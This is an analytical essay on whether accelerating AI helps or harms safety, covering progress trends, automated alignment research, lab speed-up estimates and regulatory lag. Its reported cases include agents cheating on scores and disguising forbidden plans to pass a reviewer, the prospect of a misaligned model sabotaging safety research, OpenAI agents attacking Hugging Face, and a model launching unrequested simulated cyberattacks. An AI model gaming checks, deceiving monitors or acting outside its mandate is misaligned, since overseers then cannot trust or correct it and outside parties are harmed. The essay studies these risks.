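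In the same discussion, a researcher from AI Impacts offered data that count against Christiano's claim. The group had compared two simple models of progress. In the first, a technology follows a trend that depends only on time, so progress slows after a leap until the trend catches up, and people regain all the lost time. In the second, advances of random size arrive at random moments, so a leap leaves the technology permanently ahead and people regain none of the lost time. In the group's data on AI and other technologies, a large advance did not seem to affect the percentage rate of later progress, which fits the second model.

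The group had not published this result, and the researcher cautioned that it came from a small, probably incomplete dataset without rigorous statistics. The researcher also warned that it might not hold for a technology about to level off, because most of those in the dataset were growing exponentially. The group had not tested the scenario that the researcher found most realistic, in which possible advances are limited and each one leaves fewer for later. That scenario would favour Christiano's view, and the researcher's best guess was still that he was right.

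### What happened after 2023

AI developers pushed hard after 2023, and AI capabilities have since improved faster. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, at roughly 15 points a year. In September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. The best score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. The index shows no slowdown after the rapid gains.

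METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 reduced the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gave a slower doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of the measure. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, and the best models had reached that length by then. Its results therefore show that progress accelerated up to early 2026 but cannot show whether it has slowed since.

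These trends count against the simple prediction that a burst of progress soon leads to a slowdown, but they don't refute Christiano's claim, which compares actual progress with what would have happened without the early push. Progress can speed up and still be slower than it would have been if developers had more untapped chips, money and ideas. The limits that Christiano expected to slow AI may also have little effect as long as investors can keep raising spending as quickly as they do now. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported that these four companies planned to spend 77 percent more than the year before.

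The slowdown may still come. In a 2026 discussion of his work on AI and computing power, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". But the regained time helps people prepare only if it comes before AI becomes dangerous.

As Gan noted, nobody has measured how much protection safety work provides, so nobody knows whether it became more productive as AI systems improved. But researchers clearly have more to study. In August 2026, METR published an investigation of about 1,200 OpenAI agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files while some 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Before 2020, researchers could only speculate about AI systems coordinating like this. This supports Christiano's suspicion that much of the best safety work had to wait until people could observe the risks in actual systems.

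More evidence about a danger does not by itself provide more protection. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that in 29.2 percent of runs, an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyberattack filters switched off carried out a simulated cyberattack that nobody had asked for. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent. Researchers could measure the behaviour precisely, but the newer model showed it more often. It is also unclear whether AI systems that help with safety research make its methods more effective or only produce more research.

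If people regain no time, early acceleration is harmful however much the value of safety work rises, because the formula then gives −1 for any v. A rise in that value would only make the harm smaller relative to the value of a later year. If later years are ten times as valuable, losing an early year does as much harm as losing about five weeks near the end. The evidence since 2023 thus fits the view that speeding up early AI did little harm better than the view that it did good. That evidence also makes a speed-up in 2026 look worse than one in 2010. If dangerous systems are now only a few years away, a speed-up removes time that is already valuable for safety work, and there are few later years in which people could regain any of it.

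## Whether safety research keeps pace when AI does the research

Part of the current speed-up in AI comes from AI systems that do research. This part of the speed-up is uniform only if these systems help safety research as much as they help capabilities research.

### Why both fields could speed up together

A safety team can use a model that reads the literature, writes code and runs experiments as easily as a capabilities team can, and a developer can run as many copies of it as the available chips allow. The copies may also work faster than people, which would speed up research that extra staff can't, because its steps must be done in order.

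A calculation from 2023 gives a sense of the scale. It imagined a developer training a language model for a year on a quarter of the computing power of all the AI chips then in existence. Those chips could afterwards run enough copies to produce about 20 million tokens (fragments of words) a second. Suppose that 100 tokens achieve as much as a human researcher does in one second, and that each copy produces them in ten parallel streams of 50 tokens a second. A copy then does five seconds of human work every second. It also works 24 hours a day instead of eight, so it does 15 months of research in a month. The chips could run about 40,000 of these researchers at once. (The original calculation gave 15,000, because it counted the longer working day in each copy's speed but not in the total.)

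At that pace, the 25 years of serial work in Soares's model would take 20 months, if all of it is thinking. But the figure of 100 tokens is a guess. If matching one second of human research took 1,000 tokens, the same chips would do a tenth of the work.

The calculation was for a cautious developer three months ahead of its rivals. Such a developer could stop capabilities research just before its models became too dangerous and put every copy to work on alignment. Each copy would do 45 months of research before the rivals caught up. This would be differential development, but the developer would have to recognise the right moment and stop anyone from stealing the model. Without a pause, the extra alignment research may come too late. AI will probably become useful for alignment at about the same time as for capabilities, so by the time it makes alignment research three times as fast, superintelligence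 may be only months or years away.

### The work that humans keep

If people must still do part of the research, a field as a whole speeds up less than the work done by AI. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace. For example, Anthropic's model Claude already writes so much code that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

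Let h be the share of the original work that humans must still do at the old speed, and k the factor by which AI speeds up the rest. The whole field then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

Suppose, using invented shares, that humans must still do 10 percent of capabilities work but 30 percent of safety work. If AI does the rest ten times faster, capabilities research speeds up about 5.3 times and safety research about 2.7 times. The last two columns of the table show how much safety work people and AI have finished when AI reaches the dangerous level. Without AI researchers, people would have finished 10 units by the time AI reached that level.

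| Speed of AI at its part of the work | Capabilities speed-up | Safety speed-up | Safety work done in time | Safety work done in time if the human shares are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as humans | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 times | 1.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 11.8 |
| 10 times | 5.3 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 28.2 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 30 |

If the shares are reversed, safety research speeds up 5.3 times and capabilities research 2.7 times, so the same AI nearly doubles the safety work done in time instead of halving it. If the shares were equal, both fields would speed up equally. The difference between the fields is small while AI is only twice as fast as people, so early experience with AI assistants may be of little use for predicting what happens later.

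Anything else that AI cannot speed up limits research in the same way as human work. If capabilities researchers spend much of their time waiting for large training runs, that waiting also counts toward h, and safety research could speed up more than capabilities research. Developers can also move people to safety research. If twice as many people could divide the human part of safety work perfectly, that part would take half as long, and safety research would speed up 4.5 times instead of 2.7.

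### Why safety research may need more supervision

Capabilities researchers can often tell whether an idea worked by looking at a test score or the cost of running the model. Safety researchers often have to judge whether a system will behave well in situations that nobody has tested, or whether a theoretical argument is sound. People will need to check much of this safety work themselves until they can trust AI to check it.

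Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that even careful checking would let systematic errors through. Developers train AI agents to produce work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. The agents may also make mistakes no human would make, or offer arguments no human can follow. Copies of one model share the same training and may all make the same mistake, so agreement among a thousand copies is weaker evidence than agreement among a thousand people. The paper concludes that developers need to train agents to be reliable at tasks that are hard to supervise, and there is no proven way to do that.

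If this is right, safety research might seem to speed up more than it does. A laboratory could count 5 units of finished work when only 3 would pass a careful check, and then release a model it should have held back. Errors in capabilities research are more likely to show up as a model that performs badly.

Supervision is difficult even when the AI is not trying to deceive anyone. In three automated alignment projects, each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, described in dense jargon, and researchers who read them often misunderstood them. The agents sometimes cheated to raise their scores, and the researchers found it hard to predict when. At other times, the agents improved the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task.

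A misaligned system might also do safety research badly on purpose, because successful research could lead people to change its goals. It would have less reason to sabotage capabilities research. Developers might reduce the risk of sabotage by using models too weak to deceive them reliably, or by training other models to report suspicious behaviour. However, weaker models would speed up research less, and the monitoring models would themselves have to be trustworthy.

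### Ten research areas compared

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research to forecast which ones AI would speed up tenfold first. The author spent about a week on the forecast and scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors. The scores combine the author's own judgments with ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, giving more weight to the author's. The table shows the average score in each field. A higher score means the factor makes automation easier.

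| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labour, not compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Routine engineering, not new insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little risk of sabotage | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plentiful data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
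| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

The author concluded that AI would speed up most capabilities research before safety research, but there is some overlap. Testing for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93 and methods for controlling untrusted AI scored 5.78, both higher than the 5.37 for improvements to pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Alignment theory scored lowest of all, at 4.04. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that alignment depends on new theory, the average score for safety research overstates the prospects for the part that matters most.

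Capabilities research still scores higher than safety research when the risk of sabotage is left out. The ranking depends more on how much compute limits progress. If the other weights stayed the same, the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 for safety to score as high as capabilities. The author was unsure of the weights and scores and left out several considerations, including human bottlenecks and how easily people can divide the work. The scores also measure how easy each area is to automate, not how much automation would speed it up, so they can't be used as the values of h in the formula.

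One reader disagreed about the length of tasks. Capabilities researchers usually need to measure how capable a system is. Once AI can do most week-long tasks, the obvious way to test a new version is with tasks at least that long, so feedback will arrive slowly unless researchers find a quick substitute. The reader expected that many areas of alignment research could still be done with tasks of minutes or hours. The reader also thought there was a significant chance that AI systems at about human level would not be trying to deceive anyone, in which case alignment could keep pace with capabilities.

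### When a gap would be most dangerous

In *AI safety tax dynamics*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) considers when a gap between safety and capabilities research would do the most harm. His "safety tax" is how much people must invest in safety, relative to capabilities, to stay safe at a given level of technology. Progress in most technologies, such as solar panels, does little to change people's ability to do research or reach agreements. AI may help with both, so the order in which it learns different kinds of work can raise or lower the tax on later systems.

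The human-share illustration shows how much the share of research effort needed for safety can change. Suppose staying safe takes one unit of safety progress for every ten units of capabilities progress, and that a unit of either takes the same effort before AI helps. Safety then needs about 9 percent of all research effort. If AI speeds up capabilities 5.3 times and safety 2.7 times, safety needs about 16 percent. If AI instead speeds up safety 5.3 times and capabilities 2.7 times, safety needs about 5 percent.

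Cotton-Barratt expects the tax to be low for the first systems that are about as good as people at research and strategic planning, because they would struggle to build their own power base or run a secret laboratory with enough compute to compete. He also expects it to be fairly low for strongly superintelligent systems, because earlier systems will already have worked out much of the theory and practice of alignment. He expects the tax to peak in between, when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent.

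Cotton-Barratt thinks this middle period is also when one field is most likely to get far ahead of the other. Before it, the pace at which humans can automate research limits the gap. After it, AI can automate every kind of research, and the balance depends mainly on how people divide the compute. In the middle, AI may be superhuman in some fields and still poor in others. Safety could get ahead, but he thinks capabilities research is more likely to, because its success is easier to measure and recognising a safe direction may require philosophical skill.

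Will Aldred, a commenter on the essay, doubted that this skill would arrive in time. He gave a superintelligent system a 30 to 40 percent chance of being philosophically competent by default, even if it were trying to do what its developers wanted. He pointed out that OpenAI's o1 model had improved most in subjects with clear right and wrong answers, which philosophy lacks. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment needs only a weaker skill, the ability to reason well about questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could train this skill on problems whose answers they already know. He did not claim that this skill would be enough to build an AI that people could safely put in charge of the world.

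If Cotton-Barratt is right about the peak, a speed-up that seems uniform today could become uneven just when safety research matters most. He suggests that, before that period begins, people prepare agreements to accept a high safety tax, though AI might make agreement easier. He was not very confident in the model but said he preferred being wrong to being vague.

### Speeding up protective uses of AI

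One proposal applies differential technological development within AI by speeding up applications that help humanity deal with existential risks, instead of waiting for general progress to produce them. Some of these applications, such as forecasting systems and reliable fact-checkers, would help people understand what is happening. Others would help rivals cooperate, for instance by negotiating agreements or checking that everyone keeps to them. A third group would reduce particular dangers through automated alignment research, better computer security and systems that detect new pathogens.

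Preparation could make these applications available as soon as a model can run them. Researchers can assemble training data for an AI alignment researcher, engineers can build the software it will need, and campaigners can persuade the people who control compute to reserve some for it. Even a small head start could matter if it means a protective use arrives before the danger it protects against. One group can often do this preparation alone, whereas delaying a dangerous capability may require agreement from everyone able to build it.

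A critic argued that businesses and politicians would pay for forecasting and negotiation tools anyway, so people worried about existential risk should concentrate on automating safety research. The critic thought about 5 percent of these people should make such tools a significant focus, while the proposal suggested about 30 percent. A supporter replied that the aim is to get the tools sooner, even if only slightly, and that eventual market demand does not achieve this. Some of the tools could also do harm. Systems that help people cooperate could help a small group seize power, and systems that make commitments binding could make extortion threats more credible.

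*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* adds that companies could let safety researchers use each new model for a month before capabilities researchers do. It also recommends turning more safety problems into tasks with measurable scores, because safety research lags furthest behind capabilities research on feedback quality in its comparison. But general research tools built for safety teams may speed up capabilities research too.

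In a 2026 policy proposal, the think tank IFP suggests acting only once automated AI research becomes dangerous. Experts would specify in advance which activities pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have incentives to move resources into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research that makes further automation safer. Only the second option speeds up safety directly, but both take resources away from the dangerous work.

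### What automated alignment researchers have done

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) tested whether AI can now do some of this safety research. In the experiment, Claude looked for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. Anthropic concluded that automated research was already practical for problems whose results can be graded automatically, and that designing good tests was becoming the main difficulty, rather than having and testing ideas.

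Chen, Wen and Kirchner took this further in August 2026 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten faults, including deception, flattering agreement with users and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small language model. Each agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

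The experimenters scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. Every fault had three to five tests, and a method scored zero overall unless it improved the model's results on every one. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The experimenters also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

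According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap on each of the ten faults. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human one, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour each, excluding the chips used for training. A person working for eight hours cost $1,200, at the experimenters' rate of $150 an hour.

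The comparison gives the agents an advantage, because they could revise their methods after seeing the results and the people could not. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals an average of 20 percent, but Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The experimenters do not treat the result as a direct contest. They propose that people design the tests, agents search for promising methods and people then refine them.

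A further trial tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Its best dataset, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65 percent of the safety gap. Anthropic's full alignment training, used for the released Opus 4.8, closed 72 percent. But Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the score on this same audit, which covered only the ten faults, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

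These experiments are good evidence that AI can speed up some safety research. They do not show whether safety is keeping pace, because no capabilities team did comparable work with the same agents. The basic method of proposing a change, training a model and checking the score should also work for improving capabilities. The agents did the part of safety research that is easiest to score. People still had to decide which faults mattered and make sure the tests measured them, and that work is more likely to limit the pace when AI does everything else.

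Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow when they move to harder faults. Some may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so testing a fix would take many long runs. They warn that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. This conflicts with the reader's expectation that long tasks would mainly slow capabilities research. Feedback may slow in both fields, and nobody has measured which field this would hold back more.

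The experimenters also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these, agents resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some they disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the experimenters reported involved cheating, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. A model trying to sabotage the research might be much harder to catch.

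### How far AI has sped up the laboratories

The evidence on AI research as a whole comes mostly from the companies doing it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of this research Claude does. As IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One copy of Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and another rated how automated they were.

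Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under closer direction in more than 90 percent of the work. Humans were involved in every area measured.

The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure how fast research is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, research would be only about 1.3 times as fast. The 26 percent also covers both safety and capabilities research, so it could rise quickly while safety fell behind.

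According to Anthropic's figures, safety work received about 6 percent of the company's compute for AI research and development during one week in July, but about 12 percent of the compute for the part driven by AI. The larger share in AI-driven research is mildly encouraging, but the figures don't measure what the research achieved. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so its share of compute doesn't reflect the total effort.

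Outside researchers at METR found a larger speed-up in November. After they examined internal data and interviewed staff, they assessed that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. To produce that doubling by itself, AI would have to do about 56 percent of the work ten times faster, but extra compute or staff could also account for part of it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said AI was speeding up the company's research but it was hard to say by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In his summary, METR thought AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but the pace could rise further.

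Other researchers cannot fully check the assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the removals by saying that the details could help other developers go faster. Surveying staff is not a good substitute for this evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the small sample and framing of the company's survey on how employees used its models, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately.

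OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that can complete well-defined research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The milestone covers research in general, so it does not separately measure the speed of safety research.

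A small independent test found a clearer division between engineering and judgment. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a general rule, but if the pattern is common, the field that needs more judgment will speed up less. According to the forum author's scores, that field is safety research.

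*Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that existing data may not show whether automation helps capabilities more than safety. It proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, how much companies spend on machines instead of people, and how often AI systems subvert the work. A useful test would have the same AI system assist capabilities and safety researchers on tasks of similar difficulty, then measure how much of the work survived later checking. Without such a test, a doubling of Anthropic's overall speed could mean that safety research has also doubled in speed or that it has hardly sped up at all.

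## Whether governments and institutions keep pace

Even if AI systems sped up safety research exactly as much as capabilities research, people would still have to decide what to do with the results, and many of their ways of deciding are tied to the calendar. Legislators hold hearings, diplomats spend years on a treaty, and voters wait for the next election. Wei Dai worries that a faster world leaves less time to change course, and that concern applies to politics as well as to research.

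MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, agree with Christiano that if every process in history sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. But they expect AI to speed up technology far more than it speeds up people, who will still think, talk and learn at roughly the usual rate. They compare this to living through the technological change of 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each invention and be under more pressure to act, so they would be more likely to make a serious mistake.

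### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine that everything from that century had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

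MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress in a decade. They calculate that this would take about 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, or roughly a doubling every year. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. In their conservative scenario, the research effort of AI systems grows fivefold every year once it matches human effort, which multiplies it about ten million times in a decade. Because physical experiments would slow some fields, they raise the requirement to a 10,000-fold increase, which is still far below the growth in their scenario.

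Such a decade would bring many decisions that are hard to reverse. Governments might have to respond to new weapons, stop whoever controls the best AI from seizing power, agree on who owns resources in space, and decide whether digital minds have rights. Giving each copy of an AI system a vote, for example, would hand most political power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest. People have usually taken generations to settle moral questions of this size.

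A backlog could build up if technology raises such decisions faster than governments can settle them. To use invented numbers, governments that can settle one decision a year would keep up with 50 spread over a century, but if all 50 came within ten years, 40 would still be open at the end of the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that people should prepare now, because they can't leave every decision to a later, well-aligned superintelligence. Some dangers will arrive before it does, and some agreements, such as one to share power after AI surpasses humans, are feasible only if people work on them in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not conclude that faster progress would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Preparation would be useful at any speed, but a uniform speed-up would leave less time for it.

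### Wisdom per unit of technology

In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, Tomasik asks how wise people will be when they reach a given level of technology. Wisdom here includes philosophical understanding, tolerance, and political institutions that help rivals cooperate. He grants that richer societies tend to be more reflective, but he thinks the important question for AI is whether people gain more wisdom per unit of technology when technology grows quickly or slowly.

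Tomasik suspects that slow growth is better. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had rushed close to building general AI, their beliefs and institutions would also have improved rapidly, but not as much as they have over the centuries since. He compares this to crystals, which have fewer defects when they grow slowly.

His argument can be put in an equation. Suppose people gain *a* units of wisdom each year regardless of technology, and *b* units with each unit of technological progress. Reaching technology level A at speed g takes A/g years, so on arrival their wisdom is

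W = aA/g + bA.

Speed affects only the first term. With *A* = 100, *g* = 10, *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, people arrive with 130 units of wisdom. Doubling the speed reduces this to 115. But if *a* is −3, because time brings more conflict than learning, people arrive with 70 units at the original speed and 85 at double speed. Whether speeding up helps therefore depends on whether time by itself makes people wiser.

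Tomasik thinks understanding, institutions and social norms have improved almost continuously throughout history. But that trend spans centuries, and the dispute over AI concerns years or decades, in which politics can easily get worse. He accepts that another cold war could make waiting harmful. He also mentions the investor Peter Thiel's view that growth encourages cooperation because everyone can gain at once, which would mean that *b* itself rises with speed.

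Tomasik would rather speed up wisdom than slow everything down. He favours work on social science, philosophy and institutions for international cooperation, and calls it positive-sum because people with very different values could all benefit. In an arms race, each side has to build something that can win, even if it is much worse than what that side wants. With more time, rivals could agree on a compromise that each prefers to the race. He warns that some attempts to spread wisdom, including general education and better forecasting, would also speed up technology.

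### Responding to events instead of dates

Tomasik assumes that much useful learning happens whether or not technology advances. But lawmakers may learn mainly from what AI does. If so, they will start work when a system alarms them, and faster progress will make that happen sooner.

Amodei's account of recent years in *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports this reply. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was hard to persuade most policymakers to do anything about AI, because it looked like an ordinary consumer technology. Even willing lawmakers would have struggled, since nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Rules written then might have burdened companies while missing the most serious risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws that require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents.

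Amodei thinks many policymakers became more open to action after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the most advanced models pose real risks to computer security. He then began to call for binding regulation, modelled on aircraft regulation. If he is right, an extra year in 2023 would have done little for lawmaking, so speeding up that period would have lost little and brought the useful evidence sooner.

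Faster progress makes warning signs appear sooner, but it also leaves less time between those signs and the danger. Amodei worries that early government action is at least a year behind AI. He notes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in that time.

This reply can also justify too much. Bostrom and Tomasik are sceptical of speeding up a technology to make people take its risks seriously. Tomasik points out that one can defend slowing it down because that leaves time to reflect, or speeding it up because that makes others worry while the danger is still manageable. Choosing between them requires estimating how much an earlier alarm would protect people.

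The public also has to be able to see the progress. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* includes a comment from Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, that research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. Withholding them would reduce some immediate dangers, but it would also leave legislators and voters reacting to older systems than the ones inside the laboratories.

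### Letting AI help with the decisions

AI forecasters, fact-checkers and negotiators may also help institutions work faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could explore a deal using both sides' secrets, report only the final agreement and forget the rest. They also expect AI to predict the effects of policies. People may be willing to listen to AI. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 percent, and the effect lasted a couple of months.

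Amodei gives drug approval as an example of a slow process that might speed up. New drugs typically take seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation. AI could replace some experiments with simulations, and drugs with larger effects need smaller trials. But regulators have to decide in advance what evidence they would accept, or companies will keep running unnecessary tests after the new methods work.

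How much this helps depends on how much of the decision AI can speed up. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, a frightening accident happens after six years' worth of progress, and lawmakers immediately start work on a law that takes three years to pass. In the last column of the table, half of that work, the research and drafting, speeds up along with AI, while the hearings, votes and waiting for elections take as long as before.

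| Speed of AI progress | Years from accident to danger | Years to make the law without AI's help | Years to make the law with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.25 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 1.9 |

Without help from AI, lawmakers pass the law too late if progress is more than a third faster. With that help, they can keep up if progress is about two-thirds faster, but not if it is twice as fast. They would finish sooner if the accident frightened them into skipping some hearings, though they might then write a worse law.

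MacAskill and Moorhouse think human brains and institutional schedules will limit good decisions, even with superhuman advisers. People flooded with persuasive arguments from AI may also become harder to convince, including when the AI is right.

Governments can remove some of the delay themselves. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly. A government that understands AI systems before an accident needs less time to respond to it, and it could build that understanding at any pace of AI progress.

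### What a longer wait could bring

Extra years help institutions only if they keep working reasonably well. Tomasik warns that slower economic growth could mean less trade and more hostility between countries, which could lead to war and an AI arms race.

Another worry is that only careful developers will slow down. Tomasik agrees that this could make things worse, because they would then be less likely to win the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

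The strength of this objection depends on how close the rivals are. Tomasik thought it mattered little compared with the effect of fast technology on the whole planet, and guessed that China could match America's level of humane concern within a few decades. But he was comparing long-run trends, and the whole transition to superhuman AI may take less time than that. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, and that governments have other ways to restrain China.

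The objection applies more to real policies than to a uniform slowdown, which by definition slows every developer. But even under a uniform slowdown, rivals could still catch up in some ways, such as building chip factories and stealing models, which need not slow down along with research.

### Laws and models in 2026

Laws in New York, Illinois and the European Union show how far apart the timetables for AI development and regulation are. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, about nine months after the legal publisher Mondaq reported that the state had finalised it. Amodei describes both the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Anthropic helped to pass in early 2026, as laws that require transparency from developers. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital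 Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

AI companies make progress over weeks and months. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, according to 9to5Mac and Reuters. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a High cybersecurity risk. About seven months later, in *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, Critical. The first of the postponed European rules will apply 15 months after that announcement.

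The UK AI Security Institute estimates that AI's time horizon doubles every 4.2 months. If that trend continued, AI would handle tasks about 12 times as long by the end of those 15 months. If AI progressed twice as fast and the date of the law stayed the same, the tasks would be about 140 times as long.

The comparison is limited because the European rules mostly concern everyday harms and lawmakers chose to postpone them. Lawmakers can also bring deadlines forward, so these dates reflect political will as well as the time that lawmaking requires.

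Elections are harder to speed up. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* suggests that the new Congress, with its Democratic majority, may be more likely to pass an AI law, but notes that President Trump can veto it. His term runs until January 2029, and faster AI research would lead to more new models before then.

### Calls to slow down, and the answers

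In July 2026, an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked for government support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability.

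That same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It restarted its largest planned training run only at the end of the month. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted cybersecurity tests run by outsiders and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

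In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) then called for the whole industry to slow down. He worried that AI was increasingly building its successors, and that a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack could do catastrophic damage. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He had considered the 2023 calls for a pause pointless because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the danger.

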